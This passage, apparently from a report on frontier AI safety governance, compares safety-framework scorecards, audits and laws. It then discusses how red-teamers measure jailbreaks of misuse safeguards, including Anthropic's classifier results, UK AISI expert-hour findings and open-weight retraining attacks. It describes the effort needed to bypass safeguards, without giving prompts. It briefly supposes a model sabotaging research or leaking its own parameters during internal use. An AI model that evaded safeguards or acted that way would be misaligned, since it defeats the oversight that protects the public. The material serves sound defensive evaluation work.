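The scoring involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and at least one result is puzzling. They report that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, and give xAI 0% on that criterion. But xAI's framework does set a numerical target, which is to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. They may have counted this as a measure of the model's risk rather than of its safeguards. A reader who relied on the score alone would conclude that xAI had set no such target.

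A larger limitation is that developers get credit under this method for having a process, whatever its quality. A developer can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything dangerous. It can also score well for promising an audit, even if it then chooses an incompetent auditor. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a thin public document will get an unfairly low score.

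Weighted averages can also hide large changes. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 revision that made its pause commitments conditional. The old policy scored 50% on the criterion for halting development, which makes up 3.25% of the total score. If the revised policy had scored zero on that criterion and the same on all the others, Anthropic's overall score would have dropped by 1.6 points, to just under 33%. Anthropic would then have ranked behind OpenAI, but such a small drop would be unlikely to alert anyone to so large a change in the policy.

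The method works better for comparing two versions of the same document. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, and the assessors applied the same checklist to both versions. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils responsible for safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and a specific list of things to monitor after release with a general reference to monitoring. In February 2025 xAI had committed to letting outside experts attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. Both companies weakened their written commitments without explaining why, though this doesn't prove that either became less careful.

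### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies, up to 3 June 2026, from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

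The reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

These are the grades by domain, with the number of indicators in brackets:

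| Company | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance and accountability (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
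| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers the tests that companies ran on their flagship models. The reviewers credited the three leaders with documented testing for dangerous capabilities, but found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on these models. In such a trial, researchers give some people access to a model and compare their performance on a dangerous task with that of people without access. This is one of the more direct ways to estimate *p*, an unhindered attacker's chance of success.

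No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers gave the three leaders credit for research and for supporting outside researchers, but found that none had an explicit strategy. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention".

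For safety frameworks, the index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, although the panel did its own grading. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the panel put Google DeepMind ahead. This difference may be partly because the panel looked at later versions of some frameworks, but a one-point lead doesn't establish which company has the better framework.

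The panel's comments on governance are more useful than its letter grades because they show who can overrule whom. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. The panel couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. Anthropic has an executive in charge of its policy and outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures, which helped it get the highest grade. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

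### Four editions of grades

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in December 2024. Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. Later scores are in the institute's summer 2025 scorecard, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
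|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

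OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score dropped by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ to just below it. (One passage in the 2026 report still lists the company with a C+.) If one reviewer marked OpenAI a full letter lower than before in a single domain, that alone would lower its overall score by about 0.03 with five reviewers grading the domain, or 0.02 with seven. Anthropic's scores barely changed over the year, and Google DeepMind's score has fallen by 0.07 since December. Like OpenAI's drop, these changes are too small to mean much.

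The domain grades moved more, and some of the changes are hard to explain. The institute writes that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment because of its broader tests and work with outside testers. Yet OpenAI's grade in that domain fell from B to C+ between December and July, and so did Anthropic's. The reviewers may have raised their standards as models became more capable, or found the newer tests less convincing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C+ means that everyone agreed or that some reviewers gave a B and others a D.

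Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- even though the company made its pause commitments conditional in the same period. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade and the criticism can both be reasonable, since the revised policy may be more detailed in other respects, but anyone who looked only at the grade would have missed what the reviewer considered the most important development.

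xAI's drop of 0.52 is harder to dismiss as noise. The panel found no body with defined authority to make safety decisions and no test results on whether its models could automate AI research. It also cited reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors. DeepSeek's path, from an F to a D and back, is more doubtful. Much of its decline came in risk assessment and governance, where the reviewers had little evidence to grade. Some treated the lack of reported whistleblower retaliation as mildly reassuring for companies in this position, while others simply found "not much to evaluate". A company's grade can change considerably depending on which view prevails.

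The index has also changed between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) used 34 indicators, the winter edition used 35 and the latest uses 37. The two newest indicators cover major safety incidents and military work, both in the current harms domain. The panel had six reviewers in July 2025, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (2025), and now has seven, including Trager, who is new. These changes are reasonable, since an index that ignored new kinds of harm would be worse, but they make small differences between editions impossible to interpret, particularly when reviewers also choose their own weights.

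### What a grade measures

Both methods mainly measure what companies have written and disclosed. The index, unlike SaferAI, also includes test results, incidents and lawsuits, but the institute acknowledges that it must assume company reports are truthful. The index doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose enough about it.

The choice of indicators can have odd effects. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so a company's grade for "governance and accountability" depends heavily on how it treats employees who report problems. This is worth measuring, but most readers would expect the label to mean something else. The ten information-sharing indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence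 until it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its projects, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with its assessor about policy.

The institute has a stake in the result, because it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026 and low grades help its case. Several panel members also hold strong public views. The press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes Russell asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. No developer is close to being able to prove that, and a reviewer with this standard in mind will probably grade more harshly than one who compares the companies with ordinary software firms.

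This is a better reason to doubt the grades' overall level than the companies' ranking. A panel that graded everyone too harshly would still notice that Anthropic publishes far more than DeepSeek. Readers can also check many of the underlying facts, such as whether a company has a framework or has published its whistleblowing policy. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies.

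Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open scrutiny is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral has a point about some indicators, since developers of open-weight models can't monitor their users. But customers can also remove safety controls, and developers of open models can still publish safety frameworks, as Mistral and other companies promised to do in Seoul.

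Chinese companies might have a similar complaint, because a method based on public documents is likely to underrate them. In China, companies may disclose safety information to regulators through filings and assessments rather than in voluntary public documents, so the institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. But the institute found no binding Chinese rules that explicitly address frontier risks, so the filings may contain little about the dangers that frameworks are supposed to cover.

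Neither method estimates *N*, *p* or *f*, so the grades can't be read as estimates of risk. The panel's conclusion that companies have not kept pace with the danger may well be true, but the grades don't demonstrate it. Anthropic's score was practically the same in July 2026 as a year earlier, while its models had become far more capable. The published grading method doesn't make clear whether reviewers demand more of more capable models. If they do, the flat score could mean that the company is keeping up. If identical practices earn identical grades regardless of capability, it could mean that residual risk is rising.

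### What testers can see before release

A framework is easiest to check when the company promises to publish something, because anyone can see whether it did. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded limits on cyber capability in xAI's earlier draft framework. xAI published the final version a month after the model, without those limits.

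Most commitments are much harder to check from outside. An outsider can't see whether staff tested a model before colleagues began using it, whether the chief executive read the safety report before approving a release, or whether engineers kept changing a test until the model passed. Someone has to look inside the company to check these.

Testers who examine a model before release can measure what it is able to do and try to break its safeguards, which gives them direct evidence about *p* and *f*. But they normally see one model for a limited time, and they don't see how the company uses their findings. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer their outside testers payment, and that other companies disclose little about whether theirs are free to publish. A tester who depends on being invited back has a reason to soften criticism, though payment itself needn't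 corrupt a tester, since companies in every industry pay their auditors.

The timing of external testing is another weakness. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". By then, any harm the model could do inside the company, such as sabotaging research or leaking its own parameters, could already have happened. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, so the others may be no better.

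Testers also need to be able to report bad news. All 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company without this commitment may still behave well, but when it publishes a favourable external assessment, readers can't tell whether it withheld an unfavourable one.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

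An auditor can look at records as well as models. G42 commits to a yearly external audit of compliance with its framework, and the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed called for an outside review about once a year. Anthropic limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If a framework required a report on safeguards before any release, a procedural auditor would check that staff wrote the report and that the right people approved it in time. If staff reported a 1% failure rate for the safeguards when the true rate was 20%, the company would still pass.

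A substantive audit would examine the 1% figure itself and be more useful for judging adequacy. It requires people who know how to attack a model, access to versions without safeguards, and enough time to repeat the important tests. Few companies do even the weaker kind of check internally. Seven of the 12 frameworks, including OpenAI's and Meta's, scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

Evaluators embedded in a company throughout development could notice things that visiting testers and yearly auditors miss, such as a model going into internal use before its tests are complete, or a safety team's doubts that are later left out of the final report. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, ANI reported.

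How much this adds will depend on the terms of the evaluators' access. An evaluator who can attend meetings but can't run experiments will learn mostly what staff choose to say. One who needs permission to publish can inform the company but not the public. Evaluators who work alongside a team for months may also come to share its assumptions. Banking supervisors face the same problem when they station staff inside large banks, and one remedy is to rotate those staff. Because these are pledges rather than legal duties, a company could narrow the access just when an evaluator was finding something serious.

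The same is true of the accord that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed at the White House later that month. It covers internal controls, external auditors and board committees, which closely match gaps SaferAI found in the frameworks. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty.

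### What the law adds

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which makes independent audits a legal requirement, so companies can't skip a year when the results might be awkward. The panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index saw this as a real way to influence companies, but warned that such laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously rather than letting them become box-ticking exercises.

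The warning applies particularly to audits that check whether a developer followed its own framework. Such audits can catch broken promises but not inadequate ones, and, like SB 53's fines, they give developers a reason to make vague promises. An auditor can more easily conclude that a company failed to test a model every six months than that it failed to take "appropriate" measures. SaferAI's preference for firm and specific language therefore matters more once audits are compulsory.

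Auditors also have to be competent and independent. California's AB 1405 addresses this by registering AI auditors. A register lets people see who is doing the audits and, if the state can remove auditors from it, gives the state a way to punish bad work. But registration wouldn't by itself give an auditor access to a model or stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on the register. If the company both selects and pays its auditor, the auditor still has an incentive to please the company.

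California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published frameworks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Pre-release testers can miss this period of internal use, although the state receives the company's summary rather than access to the model.

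SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This may be one of its more important provisions, because employees already have the access that outside inspectors lack, but they are a useful check only if they feel able to speak. The index's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were worse than their written policies. They especially criticized Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

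The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of inspection. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and under the AI Act the Commission can demand further documents from any developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn from the European market.

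The penalties also differ greatly. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Unlike an embedded evaluator, the Commission works from outside the company. It has to know enough to ask for the right documents, and it will often learn of a problem only after an incident, a complaint or a warning from its scientific advisers. Its powers over the European market also do little about a model that a company in California uses internally but has not released. Speed may be the hardest problem, because if an investigation takes a year, the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time it ends.

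## Testing safeguards against misuse

An auditor can check a developer's claims about its safeguards by attacking the safeguards. Specialists called red-teamers do this for developers, for government institutes or as freelancers paid a bounty for each weakness they report. Their results are the most direct evidence about *f*, the chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt. But red-teamers usually report hours of effort or counts of successful attacks, and estimating a failure rate for real attackers from those figures takes several uncertain steps.

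### The layers around a closed model

People can use a closed model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can put several obstacles between a user and a dangerous answer. It can restrict access, for example by checking customers' identities or offering some abilities only to approved organisations. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model that recognises dangerous content, then screens each request. Requests that get through reach the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous ones. If the model answers anyway, a classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

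Other layers work over days or weeks. The developer reviews logged conversations, suspends accounts that keep setting off the classifiers, and reports the worst cases to the police. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it retrains the classifiers or the model to block it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that does this every 24 hours.

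Banning accounts and fixing jailbreaks does little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer and can keep trying until something works. These measures help much more against someone who needs hundreds of answers over several months, because that person has to keep replacing accounts and finding new jailbreaks. Testers who count single answers therefore miss most of the benefit of these slower safeguards.

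The layers also have to work in the real product. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who build classifiers at Anthropic, report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. Testing the classifiers on their own would not reveal such bugs.

### What each measure misses

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues tested several classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and about 1.4% of attacks got past the best version of a design that needs very little computing power. Engineers can recalculate this figure after every change, which makes it useful for comparing designs. But it doesn't account for real attackers' ability to notice what fails and try something else. It also depends on which attacks are in the collection, so adding a thousand clumsy ones would lower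 it without making anyone safer.

The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is more informative because the attackers can adapt. Testers give skilled people a set of forbidden questions and record how long they take to find one method that works on most or all of them. This measures the effort of finding the method, and anyone who later buys it or reads about it online needs far less. The result also depends on who the experts are and what counts as success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, the company replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

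In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks that covers much of what expert hours leave out. It grades a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that took months to discover gets the lowest rating if it only unlocks what public tools already offer. Because the scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, a jailbreak's rating can fall even if the model doesn't change, just as marginal risk falls when rivals catch up.

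A model that refused everything would withstand every attack, so testers also need to know how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Developers often report the share of all traffic refused, but that figure includes some correct refusals and doesn't show which users are refused most. At a rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, a virologist might run into refusals every day while most users never see one. Blocking dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones is harder in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. For Fable 5, Anthropic enlarged what it calls the "safety margin", knowingly blocking more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. A developer can nearly always make its safeguards look stronger this way, so attack results mean little without the refusal rate.

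Running cost doesn't measure protection, but it affects how many models and how much traffic a developer will protect. Time to repair may matter as much as expert hours, yet there is little public data on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want an independent clearinghouse to publish repair times for every model. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that both companies' programmes for reporting biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks impose broad confidentiality agreements. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing, but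 he also has first-hand experience of how developers respond to reports.

### Forty times the effort, and still a way in

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 contains the best-known measurements of how long experts need to bypass safeguards. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the earlier system. Bypassing the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop one like the second.

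Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, and these reliably drew out forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. The same tests can show that safeguards are "improving", because jailbreaks take more effort to find, and "insufficient", because testers still find them. But safeguards could all eventually fail against experts and still stop nearly everyone who would attempt an attack, so whether they are insufficient also depends on who the attackers are and how long they would keep trying.

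The evidence for "improving" is also narrower than the 40-fold figure suggests. It comes from two unnamed systems in one of the best-defended areas, so part of the difference may be between developers rather than over time. Differences between developers are large. Among recent releases, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Protection also varied within a single system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written on the institute's behalf, reported that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

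The institute found little sign that smarter models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Its explanation is that safeguards are strong mainly where developers have worked on them. If so, there is little reason to expect protection to improve automatically as capabilities grow, but a company with weak safeguards could probably catch up by copying better ones.

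Later tests suggest that developers have also strengthened their safeguards against cyber misuse, but have not closed the gap. The Decoder reported that the institute's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. That is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for content outside biology, though the requests differed. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

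A quick repair is reassuring only if it also blocks close variants of the attack, and the repairs to GPT-5.6 may not have done so. Penligent, a security company, writes in its summary of OpenAI's system card that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic that repairs can cover variants, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also report that a study by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

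### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it tests its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules describing harmful and permissible content. They had AI models generate training examples from it, then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2025 design required 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

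Cunningham and colleagues went on to compare four designs. Their "last generation" still used separate classifiers for requests and answers. They replaced these with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. To save money, they then had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

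The version described as production-grade screens traffic with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces this activity anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. The probe's scores agreed less with those of separate classifiers than those classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This makes it more useful to combine the probe with the larger classifier, because a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the other.

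The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got the model to answer at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An AI model graded the answers.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Methods that answered all eight | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
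|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production-grade system is much cheaper to run. If the last generation cost about as much to run as the 2025 design, the new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The refusal rate is much lower than with the 2025 design, but it has fallen only from 0.073% to 0.050% since the last generation and is slightly higher than with the two intermediate designs.

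The gain in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small. If the production-grade system were no better than the last generation, red-teamers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that each discovery was independent. The data can't show whether the production-grade system is more robust than the two designs before it. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the model behind the classifiers partway through, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

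The improvement looks smaller when measured in expert hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours to find, while the four methods that answered all eight questions on the previous generation took an average of 27 hours. A better sign is that red-teamers found no other high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

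No bounty hunter found a method that answered all eight questions on the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production-grade system's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty programme, so it doesn't show that such experts would fail to break it. Anthropic writes that government testers in Britain and the United States also found vulnerabilities in earlier versions of the classifiers, before and after release.

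A jailbreak can also make the answers it extracts less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test with four choices per question, where guessing would score 25%. When Cunningham and colleagues used two evasive methods that had worked against older classifiers, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker using the worse method would in effect be getting advice from a much weaker model. But the large difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less, as the researchers acknowledge.

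### From expert hours to a claim about harm

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, show how a developer could turn red-team results into a safety case, a structured argument that risk is below a stated limit. Their case covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count it as an "attempt" when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

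Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a novice attempting misuse would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers from the model, and each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer tests account bans separately, since repeatedly banning the red-teamers would waste their time. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their hours, based on how long another team took to get past the identity checks.

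The yearly risk is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage a success would cause, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f<sub>T</sub>*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The developer calculates *R* for a world without its model and again for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk the model adds. Safeguards enter through

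$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+J(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where *r* is the number of requests an attacker has had answered, *Q* is how many an attacker with an unprotected model makes per day, and *J*(*r*) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. The equation treats safeguards purely as a delay. An attacker who has spent that extra time is exactly as far along as one who never had to.

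An example with invented numbers shows why this delay matters. Suppose 100 novices a year begin an attempt, half of those remaining give up each month, and anyone who finishes the work has a 2% chance of success. The work takes five months without AI and two months with an unprotected model. A working month has 21 seven-hour days.

| Situation | Months of work | Novices who finish | Successes per year | Added by the model |
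|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 5 | 3.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 2 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Safeguards cost 7 hours, once | 2.05 | 24.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Safeguards cost 350 hours in total | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

If a novice could match the institute's expert and get past the safeguards permanently in seven hours, the safeguards would hardly reduce the risk, because one extra day makes almost no difference to a two-month project. If a novice needed 50 times as long (350 hours), or lost that much time to repeated bans and repairs, the safeguards would remove more than 90% of the added risk. The remaining added risk of 0.03 events a year would still be about three times the earlier limit of 0.01. How much the 40-fold rise in expert time reduces risk therefore depends on how much slower novices are and how often they have to start again.

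### Who would persist, and how soon the developer would notice

Seven hours of skilled work at $300 an hour would cost $2,100, well within the novice's budget. It would be harder to find a skilled person who is willing to help and won't report the buyer. Bounties make this harder still by giving experts a legal way to sell jailbreaks, and Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 is more than the novice's entire budget. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

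A well-funded group can put far more effort than a novice into getting past the safeguards. The 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's production-grade system amount to about one person's working year, and ten people could match that in a little over four weeks. The safety case doesn't cover such groups. It relies on a separate claim that the model adds significant risk only by helping novices, and a developer would have to support that claim with evidence about what experts gain from the model.

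Nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist, so Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts. The estimated risk depends heavily on the experts' answers. If 30% of the novices in the example gave up each month instead of half, the model protected by 350 hours of obstacles would add about two and a half times as much risk. People determined enough to plan a mass killing may well be more persistent than experts assume.

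The developer also has to react when its safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone and the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices need time to make progress. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month would act in time.

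That month starts only when the developer learns of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to keep attacking the system after release and to search social media and black markets for new methods, partly because more people will be trying to evade the safeguards by then, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in its summary. A developer that leaves reports unread could lose weeks. Once it decides to act, it can cut off access quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order that took effect immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the order required Anthropic to act, and a company with only an uncertain risk estimate would probably hesitate longer.

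The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues admit that a developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough to harms that an attacker can cause in days or with a few requests. According to Penligent's summary, the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks supported long hacking tasks carried out by agents. If an agent can finish such a task within hours, even daily repairs may come too late to protect the first victims.

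Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, which is a good reason not to trust any single result from it. But developers can still use it to see which missing facts matter most. A developer that announces a 40-fold increase in expert hours without estimating novices' speed, their persistence or its own response time hasn't yet made a claim about harm.

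### Open-weight models

These measures are less useful once anyone can download a model. The outer layers no longer protect it, and time to repair is irrelevant because the developer can't fix copies that people already have. The refusal rate and the hours needed for a jailbreak also matter less, because an attacker can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. One person can do this and share the altered copy, and anyone who uses that copy has no safeguards to evade.

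The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove trained-in refusals with few resources. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but the institute found that open-weight models took about as long to attack as the less well-defended closed systems. A closed model with poor safeguards may therefore offer little more protection than an open-weight model at first, but its developer can still improve those safeguards.

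A better test for an open-weight model is how much further training its protections survive. Protections added after the main training have done poorly on this test. Clymer and colleagues point to research showing that current "unlearning" methods are fragile and that attackers can get round them. Some developers of tamper-resistant methods claimed that theirs were much more durable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could make an apparently durable protection fail. A protection that survives one retraining run may therefore have been tested only against a weak attack.

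Removing dangerous material before training has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, over ten times as much as the earlier methods tested could withstand. They showed no loss of ordinary abilities. This is encouraging, but training a model of that size on 300 million tokens would take roughly a day or less on one high-end AI chip, so an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting enough relevant text.

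Another weakness of filtering is that the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering may also be harder to apply where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily, as in cybersecurity. The institute describes the evidence for filtering as early and says it is still unclear how precisely developers can target the filtering. A developer deciding whether to release a model's parameters would therefore need to have its best experts test retraining first, since it can't fix anything they miss after release.

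## How far the safety tests can be trusted

When testers find nothing dangerous in a new model, they may have missed a danger. Their result is therefore much weaker evidence than a red-teamer's success in getting past a safeguard, which shows that the safeguard can fail. Developers still depend on tests that find nothing when they decide how strong a model's safeguards should be.

### From a test to a decision

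To test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer gives it tasks that a model past the threshold should be able to do, along with the tools an attacker might have. The developer then compares the model's scores with those of earlier models or human experts. Staff use these scores and outside testers' findings to decide whether they can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

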